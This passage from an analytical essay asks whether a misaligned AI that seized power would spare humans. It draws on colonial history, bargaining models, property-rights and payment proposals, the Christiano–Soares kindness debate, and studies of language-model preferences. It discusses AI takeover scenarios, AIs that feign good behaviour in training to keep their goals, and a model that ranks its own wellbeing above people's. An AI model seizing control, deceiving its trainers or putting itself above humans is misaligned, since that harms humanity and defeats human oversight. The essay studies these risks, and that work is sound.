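Colonial history is a better guide to what happens when people who can own land and bargain face a much stronger power. In North America, Europeans and Indigenous peoples traded furs and deerskins for generations. For a time, Massachusetts even accepted wampum, the shell beads that some of these peoples made, as money. The trade gave European buyers a reason to stay on good terms with their suppliers. But hunting depleted the animals, and later settlers mostly wanted land, which was worth more to them than anything its inhabitants could sell.

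In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people exaggerate how much conquerors usually took. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors let the people they conquered keep some property. These are fair examples, but all these conquerors wanted taxes, tribute or labour from the people they ruled, which a self-sufficient AI would not need. Millions of Indians also died in famines under British rule, even though Indians had kept some of their property.

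The Cherokees did much of what American officials had asked of them. President Thomas Jefferson hoped that Indigenous peoples would take up European-style farming, which needed less land, and then sell the land they no longer needed. Many Cherokees began farming this way. They also adopted a written constitution, and the Supreme Court upheld their rights against the state of Georgia in 1832. The US government expelled them anyway in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. Assadi argues that the policy also harmed Americans, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made later wars more costly. He may be right, but this harm to Americans did not prevent the expulsion.

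Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the colonists' interests. In the 1820s and early 1830s, the colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population in a war, then sent the roughly 200 people they could capture or persuade to surrender to an island settlement, where most died. Thousands of people living today descend from the Aboriginal Tasmanians, so Assadi is mistaken in writing that they gradually died out. Many of these descendants trace their ancestry to women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. The sealers had abducted or bartered for many of these women and relied on their skill at hunting, which helped some of them survive, but often in conditions close to slavery.

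In these cases, an interest in trade did little to stop the stronger side from harming people once it wanted their land more than their goods. None of the cases isolates the effect of trade, however, because disease killed more Indigenous Americans than war did, and colonial governments often had religious or racial motives that an AI might lack.

### Settling instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, argues that a misaligned AI would probably rather negotiate with humans than fight them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the general idea with two sides that each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of everything. Each side can expect to end up with 40 per cent on average if they fight, so both would prefer any deal that gives them more than that.

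The same calculation looks much worse for the weaker side when the odds are uneven. Suppose the AI would win with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of all resources. If it cares only about how much it expects to end up with, it won't accept less than p × (1 − d). The most that humans can get from a settlement is therefore:

human share = 1 − p × (1 − d)

| AI's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | Most that humans could get |
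|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | about 2 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.01 per cent | about 0.02 per cent |

People need more than 0.02 per cent of the Earth to live on. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, eight billion people would need almost 5 per cent of the world's ice-free land. At that density, 0.02 per cent of that land would hold about 34 million people. An AI could therefore prefer negotiation to war, as Barnett expects, and still offer terms under which nearly everybody died.

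But a small share of a much larger economy could be plenty. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about two billion times as much energy as people use now. If an AI promised humans that share once it had built its solar collectors, and fed them in the meantime, they could end up extremely rich. However, the AI would be far stronger by the time it had to keep its promise, so breaking it would be easier than making it had been.

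Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because whoever broke it could also destroy the courts. They instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. Someone might sell an AI computing time in return for a medical discovery, and a court could enforce a contract that small.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a successful surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000 points and leaves the victim with nothing. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. An ordinary trade earns each side only three points, but they can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has earned more than it would have from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein also cite some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less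 religious violence, for example. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace.

The model ends the game when an attacker wins 5,000 points, so it leaves out what the attacker could gain afterwards. An AI that seized people's land and power stations could keep using them. If they earned it four points in the time trade would have earned it three, peaceful trade would never catch up. This is the same problem as upkeep. Communities that stayed at peace because they traded still needed each other, whereas a self-sufficient AI would not need people.

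Salib and Goldstein propose rights for moderately powerful AIs, which would find a war with humans risky and still have something to gain from people. They want these AIs to have duties as well, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and not investing in weapons. If AIs were so powerful that they would lose almost nothing in a war, they think humans would die whether or not they had granted the AIs rights.

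### Would AIs respect property?

Assadi's case for property rights doesn't depend on human work being worth anything. He argues that AIs would need secure property in their dealings with each other, so robbing humans would be dangerous even if it were easy. Every AI that saw it happen would have to wonder whether it might be robbed next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

He compares this with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, and Alaskans couldn't stop them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also points to the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and seized peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon had to allow some private property again. An AI that expected newer models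 to overtake it would have an extra reason to support rules that protect the weak.

Assadi recognises that this wouldn't restrain a single AI with no rivals, or a group of AIs that could coordinate well enough not to need property law. AIs might also agree that only AIs can own things. He thinks this is less likely if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually and work in organisations alongside people. He points out that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him.

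The treatment of the Cherokees also counts against this argument. Georgia gave away their land to white citizens by lottery, and Americans went on trusting their own title deeds. Under the Bolsheviks, anyone might be the next to lose their property, but white Georgians knew that the lottery wouldn't take their farms. Humans and machines would be at least as easy to tell apart as Cherokees and white Georgians. Property rights might therefore protect people if AIs were divided among themselves and many had human partners. They would protect people much less if the AIs had taken over by acting together, though even then the new rulers might leave some people's property alone, as the British did in India.

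### Paying an AI not to rebel

Humans could also try to buy an AI's cooperation before it was strong enough to take over. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcast host Wiblin in February 2026 that developers should pay AIs for their work and offer money to any AI that could show it was misaligned. The amount an AI would want depends on its chance of taking over and its attitude to risk. MacAskill values the world at roughly $1 quadrillion. An AI that valued every dollar equally and had an even chance of taking over would want $500 trillion to give up the attempt. If its chance were one in a billion, $1 million would be enough.

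*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI might prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but that preference alone wouldn't keep it from attempting a takeover. An AI that valued money by its square root would choose the $40, yet would still require $250 trillion to give up an even chance of taking over. An AI that valued every doubling of its money equally would accept much less, about $32 billion if failure would leave it with $1 million.

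To make a deal with humans, an AI would also have to believe that they would pay. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats this as a fundamental difficulty and says an AI would want better terms to compensate for the risk that humans would break their word. It proposes deals with early misaligned AIs, which are unlikely to succeed in taking over but could help humans stop more dangerous AIs later. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* considers deals in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans promise to pay it afterwards if they can verify that it complied.

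AIs currently have no legal right to enforce such a promise. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib thinks AIs should be able to own property and make contracts whether or not they are conscious, since corporations already can without being conscious. Legal rights wouldn't remove all of an AI's doubts. MacAskill notes that developers control everything an AI sees, so it might suspect that the offer was only a test they had already run thousands of times.

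These payments could make a takeover less likely, but they wouldn't do much for people after one. Once an AI has taken over, it no longer has to gamble, and humans have nothing to offer that it can't take. Risk aversion could then help or harm people. An AI that valued extra resources less would gain less from stripping the Earth, but it might also be more inclined to remove anyone who could threaten what it already had.

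### When states and firms no longer need people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their protection through gradual improvements in AI, without any war or sudden takeover. States and firms serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while a firm needs workers and customers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to keep people healthy and content, and people can no longer pressure them by striking or refusing orders.

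Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in different parts of society to reinforce each other. Economic power shapes politics and culture, which affect who gets rich. Humans could permanently lose their influence this way even if no AI ever rebelled.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test of this idea. Their governments depend less on taxes, and on average they are less democratic. But the Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with healthcare and a comfortable living, so a state that doesn't need people's taxes won't necessarily let them starve. The rulers of these countries are human, however, and rely on other humans as soldiers and police.

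Losing influence could also make people much more vulnerable to starvation. The economist Noah Smith, who thinks comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid jobs, accepts that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI uses. Newman replies that Smith is then relying on politics rather than comparative advantage. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments would have the least reason to step in when people most needed them to. A government that limited AI's energy use might also fall behind a rival that didn't.

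Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that people will stop earning wages, but points out that a small fraction of them will still own capital and receive a large income from it. He also doubts that powerful people would let well-behaved AIs push them aside. He finds the argument convincing only in versions that involve either misaligned AIs or a few humans taking power from everyone else. This is a good objection to the claim that people could lose control even if AIs did what their developers wanted, but it is much less reassuring if the AIs are misaligned.

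Living on capital is also more precarious than living on wages. Someone who loses their savings today can still get a job, but someone whose work is worthless would depend entirely on the state to protect what they owned. Owners might end up like the British king, who cannot freely spend the taxes collected in his name. But British kings lost their power partly through violence. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed. Human leaders who saw that they were losing power might also fight, so a gradual loss of control could end in the kind of conflict that gives AIs a reason to kill people.

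Even if Davidson is right that human owners would keep their wealth, most people own very little. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. The owners and their families could be numerous enough to prevent human extinction. But unless they or their governments shared the income, billions of other people would have no wages and almost nothing to sell.

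## Whether an AI would care about humans slightly

People who have nothing to sell and can't defend what they own will survive only if someone with power wants them to. After a takeover, the AI might want this. A slight preference would be enough, since keeping everyone alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources a patient AI could eventually reach. In 2023 Christiano and Soares debated whether a misaligned AI would care even that much.

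Christiano uses "kindness" in a narrow sense, to mean caring about what any weak creatures want for themselves. Someone who merely liked the look of cows might prefer an artificial cow designed to look even better, while a kind person would want the real cows to get what they want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this. Soares calls the same thing "pseudokindness" because he thinks the everyday word has too many other associations. Neither asks whether an AI would make large sacrifices for people.

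### The argument from human kindness

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks they collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. By that estimate, anyone who is sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is sure that it would be at least a million times less kind than humans. Christiano asks what could justify that confidence.

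He also argues from the way minds are put together. People have a great many preferences, which differ from person to person and often conflict within the same person. If an AI's preferences are just as messy, there are many chances for one of them to favour weak creatures. Suppose an AI has n independent preferences, and each has a probability q of being kind in the relevant sense. The chance that at least one is kind is:

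1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a thousand, the chance is 1 per cent for an AI with 10 preferences, 10 per cent for one with 100, and 63 per cent for one with 1,000. Nobody knows q or n, and an AI's preferences may not be independent, so the formula only shows why Christiano expects messiness to help.

Training might not remove a slight preference for helping humans. An AI that would give up a trillionth of its resources for others performs almost exactly as well as one that would give up nothing, so training would barely select against the preference. It may not select for it either. Christiano thinks that whether a mind ends up slightly kind depends mostly on quirks of how it forms, so he gives a lot of weight to the one case we can observe.

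Yudkowsky draws a gloomier conclusion from the same messiness. In his essay on why superintelligences won't spare Earth, he suggests that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be so open-ended that the AI could always satisfy it further by using more energy. Both men could be right, because an AI could want all of the Sun's output and also care slightly about people. But Yudkowsky's claim assumes less, because any of countless open-ended wants would lead an AI to seek more energy, while only a few kinds of want would protect us.

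The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the premise, shared by both arguments, that AIs will have many different motives. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he says they give no strong argument for it. An AI might instead care only about some version of the reward it received in training.

### Whether humans are a fluke

Most of the objections to Christiano are attempts to explain why people are kind in a way that wouldn't apply to AIs.

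Soares and Yudkowsky believe that nobody knows how to give an AI the values its developers choose. Christiano replies that kind humans evolved without anyone intending it. So even if developers can't reliably make an AI kind, it might turn out kind by accident.

Humans may also be treating their own peculiarities as universal. The usual comparison is with a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. People who asked whether an AI would like art would be making this mistake, because they would think of the question only because they like art themselves. But Christiano points out that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would wonder whether the AI would kill it. This seems to answer the objection logically, although he still has a sample of only one species.

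Some people think kindness is an accident of evolution, which gave us a strong attachment to babies and relatives, but the genome was too small to specify exactly who should receive it. Christiano answers that people can easily tell relatives from strangers, and the powerful from the weak, yet they still care a little about weak strangers. He adds that AI training is imprecise too, and that developers reward AIs for doing what people like and for seeming kind. If anything, our ancestors had more to gain from being unkind than AIs do in training. He considers the evolutionary explanation speculative, but so is his own expectation that training would go wrong in a way that helps humans.

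Yudkowsky has given a longer list of about ten causes of human kindness. Early humans needed to trade favours, for example, and they lived among allies. They couldn't calculate exactly which people they would benefit from helping, and they understood others partly by imagining themselves in their place. Religion also encouraged kindness. Christiano reads him as giving aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being nice, and AIs trained with current methods almost no chance, because so many things had to happen in the right way for kindness to develop.

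But a long list of causes can make kindness less surprising. If ten similar, independent causes each add a random amount to a species' kindness, the total varies less relative to its average than any single cause does, by a factor of √10, or about three. Humans are then less likely to be an extreme case. This is a good reply for aliens, but it is weaker for AIs, which never had babies or lived in small bands. Christiano therefore has to suppose that other causes would replace the missing ones. He suggests that AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and that kindness to humans is usually rewarded during training.

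Yudkowsky expects this sort of training to fail in the way evolution did with food and sex. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had sex, but once people had more options, they invented things like ice cream and condoms, which let them have the pleasure without the benefit to their genes. An AI that learnt to please people might similarly find a substitute for them. Christiano thinks this is a double standard, because Yudkowsky accepts that similar and apparently weaker pressures left humans with a kindness that has lasted into the modern world.

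Human kindness might come from a culture in which generations of neighbours punished people who were unkind, and AIs will have no such history. Christiano replies that human kindness now extends to creatures that never took part in that culture. A later commenter argued that people learnt to care for each other well partly because those being cared for could complain and make them change. After a takeover, people could still complain, but they couldn't make the AI listen. This is a better reason to doubt that an AI would look after people well than to doubt that it would care at all.

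### What happens as AIs become cleverer

Christiano found one objection compelling. Natural selection made humans kind while they were too stupid to work out when kindness didn't benefit them. If it had kept shaping them just as strongly after they became clever, it might eventually have removed their kindness. Developers, however, do keep training AIs as the AIs become cleverer.

He replies that further training removes kindness only if kindness is a disadvantage in the tasks the AI trains on. Being indifferent to people doesn't help an AI answer questions about plumbing, but it might help a good deal if the AI runs a business against ruthless competitors. He agrees that if developers train an AI for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability, it will eventually stop being kind.

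This leaves more room for slight caring than for strong caring. A concern strong enough to make an AI turn down a profitable but cruel plan affects its score in training. A concern worth a trillionth of its resources might never change a decision in training. Training would then not push against the concern, but it would not push the AI towards it either, so the concern might never develop. One participant in the exchange came to think that kind aliens were more likely, but still expected AIs to behave kindly without valuing kindness.

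Competition between AIs could continue the selection after training ends. Another commenter imagines many generations of AIs building other AIs, in which those that grab resources fastest become the most common, until any small concern for people has disappeared. Sparing people would probably use too small a share of ongoing resources to cause this. If one population of AIs used a billionth of its resources on humans and otherwise doubled as fast as its rivals, it would be less than a millionth behind after 1,000 doublings. A delay at the beginning would matter much more.

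The same commenter notes that patient AIs could avoid the selection by competing as hard as possible now and acting on their other values later, after reaching secure agreements. That would work for an AI that wanted to write poetry, but not for one that wanted the people now on Earth to live, because people would die while it waited.

### Caring in the wrong way

Soares's main objection is that an AI is very unlikely to care about satisfying weak creatures' preferences in precisely the right way, because satisfying somebody's preferences could mean so many things. He concedes that if an AI did spend a trillionth of its resources on this, people alive today would have a decent chance of enjoying their future.

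An AI that cared slightly about people's preferences could go by what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls a version of the last of these "coherent extrapolated volition". These choices can lead to very different lives for people. Soares imagines an AI that grants people's wishes, so that only the most careful and conscientious manage to stay alive and well. He also considers a baby. If the AI satisfied the baby's current preferences, it might never let the baby grow up.

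In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring about people is a narrow target that an AI could miss in various ways. An AI might grant any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wished for the destruction of humanity. It might value all living things almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they came to hate them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and mainly expect that an AI wouldn't care about people even in ways like these.

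The examples are better evidence that people would probably not flourish than that they would die. In at least four of the supplement's seven examples, some people go on living in their own bodies, though they may be miserable, manipulated or stuck. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a wonderful future, and far fewer outcomes include that than include human survival.

Christiano replies that it doesn't take a rare kind of caring to help someone without doing anything they consider as bad as murder. If ordinary people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, the people would stop and try something else. He imagines a weaker species debating whether humans, who gain nothing by killing them, will murder them all. He thinks it would be strange for one of them to predict that humans would help in a way that was as bad as murder. He makes a partial exception for utilitarians, who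 judge actions by the total well-being they produce and might insist on an improvement that nobody wanted.

Soares isn't convinced that people are kind even in this sense. He guesses that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. He adds that people who offered the aliens both power and wisdom might easily get the order wrong, and that a teenager with unlimited power, for example, might permanently commit to a foolish philosophy.

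Another participant asked why the humans couldn't leave the aliens alone. Leaving people alone looks easier for an AI than granting their wishes, because it wouldn't have to understand them very well. But after a takeover, that might not be enough. If the AI's industry was heating the planet or taking the farmland, people would survive only if the AI also treated their habitable environment as something to leave alone, or built them another.

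The exchange led Soares to think it more plausible that a misaligned AI with more or less random values would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. He gave this a chance of at least one in 1,000 and said he would think about it further. People warped badly enough would count as dead by some definitions of survival, but this is a different prediction from indifferent AIs using everyone for their atoms.

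### How other preferences could distort a small one

Even if an AI wanted to preserve people, it would also want other things. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the human wish to protect nature. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI with drives a little like curiosity and conservationism could preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself.

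People have already started editing nature in this way. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, governments wiped out the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, from the southern United States to Panama by releasing sterile males. The fly has since spread back north. Hardly anyone who cares about wildlife objected to the eradication. An AI might similarly see some human trait as something to remove.

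An AI's values could also become distorted as it thought more carefully about them. One participant compared this with the way people stopped caring about the gods who were supposed to make crops grow. They stopped because they concluded that "gods" was a poor description of anything real, not because they had become heartless. An AI that began by caring about what existing people want might likewise decide that "existing", "people" and "want" were confused ideas. It might then care about some idealised human that nobody alive resembled.

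Others replied that an AI that started with any kindness would avoid ways of thinking that led to conclusions it found horrifying. Greenblatt thinks that most people, after reflection, would still want to keep alive anyone who preferred to go on living. These are all guesses, because nobody has seen where very long reflection leads a mind. The worry about gods does at least show that an AI could sincerely care about people at first and still kill them later.

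### From a share of motives to a share of resources

Suppose people do get a small weight among an AI's preferences. It doesn't follow that they would get an equally small share of its resources. Let x be the resources it spends on people, y the resources it spends on everything else, and w the weight it gives to people. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, the AI maximises:

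w × x + (1 − w) × y

If w, the weight the AI gives to people, is less than half, the AI does best by spending everything on y, its other goal. Even with 49 per cent of the weight, people could get nothing. One commenter gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than making apples 1 per cent of their shopping.

The result is very different if the AI values each extra unit less than the one before. One simple version is:

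w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(y)

The AI then does best by spending a share w of its resources on people. If w is a billionth, people get a billionth of the resources, which might be enough to keep everyone alive. Groups that bargain over a shared budget can behave somewhat like this too, since each faction may get something. The mathematics can't show whether an AI would care about people in this way. Greenblatt thinks caring that scales with wealth is fairly natural, while his critic thinks it describes people and parliaments better than AIs trained to maximise a score.

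Both formulas describe an AI that cares only about outcomes. Such an AI would compare keeping people alive with whatever else it could make from the matter and energy they need. An AI that also minded killing could leave us alone even if it thought we were a poor use of those resources. Greenblatt says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

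Carlsmith explores this difference in an essay on being nicer than "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. In theory, a utilitarian with unlimited power would also have reason to replace human bodies, because some other arrangement of matter would produce more pleasure. Carlsmith thinks human niceness works differently, since it gives weight to what others want simply because they want it. He finds it plausible that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-lovers should mostly leave it alone, even if they found paperclips dull.

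Yudkowsky agrees that people are nice in this way. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky considers this niceness specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and doesn't expect AIs to develop it by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith sets that question aside and doesn't claim that many kinds of mind would share this ethic. He shows that a mind could want very different things from its neighbours without killing them, but not that an AI is likely to be such a mind.

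An AI's objection to killing people might also not cover every way it could cause their deaths. Human morality and law usually treat killing someone as worse than letting them die, and an AI that had learnt this distinction from us might refuse to hunt people down but let its factories make the planet too hot for them to survive. To protect people from this, its objection would have to include deaths it caused as a side effect.

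Small preferences could also do harm. The critic with the fruit example points out that if an AI acts on tiny motives, some of them might require removing us from Earth, such as a wish to restore the ecosystem or make the planet more beautiful. Greenblatt replies that an AI could usually damage Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else using very few resources. That reply addresses motives about the planet, but not motives about the people themselves.

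### Fascination and historical interest

In "Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares question whether an AI would feel anything like the fascination that might lead it to keep humans. Chess programs win without the determination that human players need, and an AI could investigate the world thoroughly without curiosity.

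Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if an AI valued interesting things, it could make something more interesting than humans out of the same matter and energy. It could build other minds to study, and for almost any set of values the most fascinating possible mind wouldn't be human. This follows from the supplement's general claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If the AI did find something like a human the most fascinating thing possible, they expect the outcome to be horrible, because the AI would have a use for us that we hadn't chosen.

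The argument that an AI would have better options than keeping humans is strong if the AI puts all its resources into the single most interesting thing. It is weaker if the AI gets diminishing returns from studying each subject, because it might then study millions of things, including us. Similarly, a biologist can study finches without believing that they are the most interesting possible arrangement of their atoms.

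If an AI cared about its history, humans would have one advantage over anything it could build, because only humans created it. But such an AI could keep records or preserved brains instead of living people. After the world eradicated smallpox, governments kept samples of the virus in two laboratories, partly so that scientists could go on studying it. The samples were enough for the scientists, and nobody thought the disease had to keep circulating.

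### What people do to animals

Christiano's only example of a powerful mind among weak creatures is humanity, so it matters how people treat animals. By a widely used estimate, the world spent about $130 billion on conserving nature in 2019, or about 0.15 per cent of its output, which is 1,500 times Christiano's millionth. Protected areas cover about 17 per cent of the world's land. People sometimes work hard to save a very small number of animals. In 1987 only 27 California condors were left, all in captivity, and a breeding programme has since raised the number to more than 500.

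Much of this spending protects forests, water supplies and views that people enjoy, so it overstates how much they care about what animals want. Spending on behalf of farm animals is a stricter test, since hardly anyone gains from it personally. By rough estimates, groups that campaign for these animals spend a few hundred million dollars a year, or a few millionths of world output. On this narrower measure, Christiano's figure is about right, but "much more" than a millionth looks doubtful.

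Humans also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens. Livestock outweigh wild mammals by about 15 to one. Governments spend two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage nature as the world spends on conserving it. One commenter objected to Christiano that people devote far more to things animals would hate than to things the animals would want. If only a millionth of an AI's preferences favored being kind to us, that would do nothing for us if the AI had a much stronger preference for us to be dead or in cages.

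But factory farming shows that people won't make a large sacrifice for chickens, and it is much weaker evidence about whether they would make a tiny one. People spend more than $1 trillion a year on meat, around 1 per cent of world output. Relative to wealth, giving up that much would be about ten million times as large a sacrifice as the billionth a patient AI might give up to spare humans.

The fate of wild animals is stronger evidence against Christiano's view. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early 19th century. Nobody set out to exterminate them, but hunters wanted cheap meat and farmers wanted land, and the last one died in 1914. Saving a few flocks would have taken very little effort, but almost nobody tried until it was too late. People have driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, about 1 per cent of those known. Most species have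 survived, but often in much smaller numbers.

Domestic animals show what Soares means by editing. Dogs have multiplied because humans like them, and the world now has at least 700 million dogs, compared with perhaps 250,000 wolves. But human preferences have also produced breeds that struggle to breathe. In one feeding trial, chickens of a breed sold in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of a breed from 1957, on the same diet. Many modern meat chickens have trouble walking. Breeders changed these animals a little in each generation to suit what people wanted, without hating them, and an AI could do the same to us much faster.

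However, Christiano's argument is about creatures that can explain what they want, and animals can't explain this to their breeders. People treat one another better than they treat chickens, and part of the reason may be that people can object. The history of conquest shows that objecting is often not enough. Millions of ordinary people followed Gandhi and millions followed Hitler, as another commenter noted, so an AI that learnt from people could have learnt from either.

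### Whether human-like motives would help

Developers first train most AIs on a huge amount of human writing. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely, because the AIs acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on. An AI can hardly aim at a value it has no concept of, just as natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors the aim of spreading their genes when none of them had the concept of a gene. But an AI can understand a value without caring about it.

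Soon after the book came out in 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't yet seen especially worrying cases of AIs going rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals, though he warned that this could change quickly. He still finds it plausible that current AIs' motives would look quite alien if we fully understood them. He mainly argues that alien motives needn't be fatal. An image classifier can recognise new pictures of cats even though it works very differently from human vision and makes mistakes that no person would, but it would need a much more accurate representation of a cat to produce the most cat-like image possible.

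Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that reject certain actions from AIs that pursue a certain future. If an AI tries to fill the universe with whatever best fits its idea of a happy person, a small error in that idea could ruin everything. But a slightly odd idea of a person might be good enough for an AI that only has to recognise that killing someone is wrong and refuse to do it. Carlsmith accepts the point about small errors in the first case, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares argue. He thinks they have not shown that motives that rule out actions are fragile in the same way.

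This is a good answer to the narrow-target argument, but Carlsmith uses it to explain how AIs might be kept from taking over. Here the takeover has already happened. An AI that firmly refused to deceive, steal or use force would probably not have taken over, so any objections this AI had to doing those things were probably too weak to prevent the takeover or had gaps.

A takeover would be evidence that the AI didn't care about people, but the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the caring would have been. Suppose half of the AIs capable of a takeover cared about people, and caring made them half as likely to attempt one. AIs that cared would then carry out a third of the takeovers instead of half. But an AI that cared only enough to give up a billionth of its resources for people wouldn't give up a good chance of controlling the world for them. A takeover would therefore be little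 evidence against slight caring, and much stronger evidence that the AI lacked any deep respect for what people wanted.

### How confident anyone can be

Christiano thinks arguments about the peculiarities of humans could lower the chance that an AI would be slightly kind to about 50 per cent or somewhat less, but he rejects a figure near zero. Soares restated this reasoning with his own numbers. The only known case is kind, so one might start at about 50 per cent for another kind of mind, and the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent. Greenblatt also puts the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive at roughly 50 per cent. Soares thinks the various kinds of caring would mostly end with people dead, though he said he wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent.

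Some steps in this dispute don't depend on what AIs turn out to be like. The Texan's barn is a poor objection to Christiano whatever minds are possible, and an AI that gives people a small weight can leave them either nothing or a proportional share, depending on the form of its preferences. The figures on conservation and farming are rough measurements. But the starting chance of 50 per cent and the claim that caring nearly always takes a form that kills us are both guesses from a single species. Replacing either guess would require knowing which minds training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by listing the minds we can imagine.

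Whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about humans depends largely on how its goals go wrong. If training leaves it with a distorted version of what its developers rewarded, some concern for people could easily remain, because developers reward behaviour that looks like concern. But an AI might instead acquire unrelated goals and behave well in training only so that its developers don't change them. It would then have no reason to keep behaving well after taking over.

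## What present AI models show about concern for people

Christiano had only one intelligent species to reason from. Language models are another kind of mind that researchers can examine, but they aren't independent evidence because they learned from human writing. Researchers have asked models to choose between lives and put them in invented situations where a goal conflicts with someone's survival. In 2026, researchers could also study cases in which AI agents harmed real organisations.

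### What models choose when asked

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of the world, such as one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then gave each description a score, or utility. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often the model chose the description with the higher score.

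Larger models' choices fitted these scores better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each group X, where N is the number of lives:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

"Utility Engineering" compared the numbers of American and Japanese lives to which GPT-4o assigned equal utility, and calculated that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. By the same method, the paper found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

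The ten-to-one ratio comes from the curves, and the calculation can turn a weak preference into a large ratio. If both groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (b₁ − b₂)/a. Suppose a is 0.1 and each utility has a standard deviation of 1. A model that picked one Japanese life over one American life just 56 per cent of the time would then have an exchange rate of ten to one, mostly because it hardly distinguished between one life and ten.

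The results also depend on how the question is asked. A critic who reworded the question and reran the experiment found much weaker preferences between nationalities in GPT-4o. One of the study's authors said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

The logarithm in the formula is also interesting because an AI with logarithmic preferences that gives people a small weight also gives them a fixed share of its resources. But Mazeika and colleagues fitted the logarithm to separate answers about hypothetical outcomes, which are weak evidence of how a model would divide real resources.

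Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. They took statements from the earlier study, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and kept 100 sets after checks. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. When they compared each set with 30 other statements, GPT-5.4 kept the seven versions in a consistent order only 41 per cent of the time without reasoning and 59 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54 and 74 per cent. The test is strict, since a dip of two percentage points between neighbouring versions counts as a failure, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

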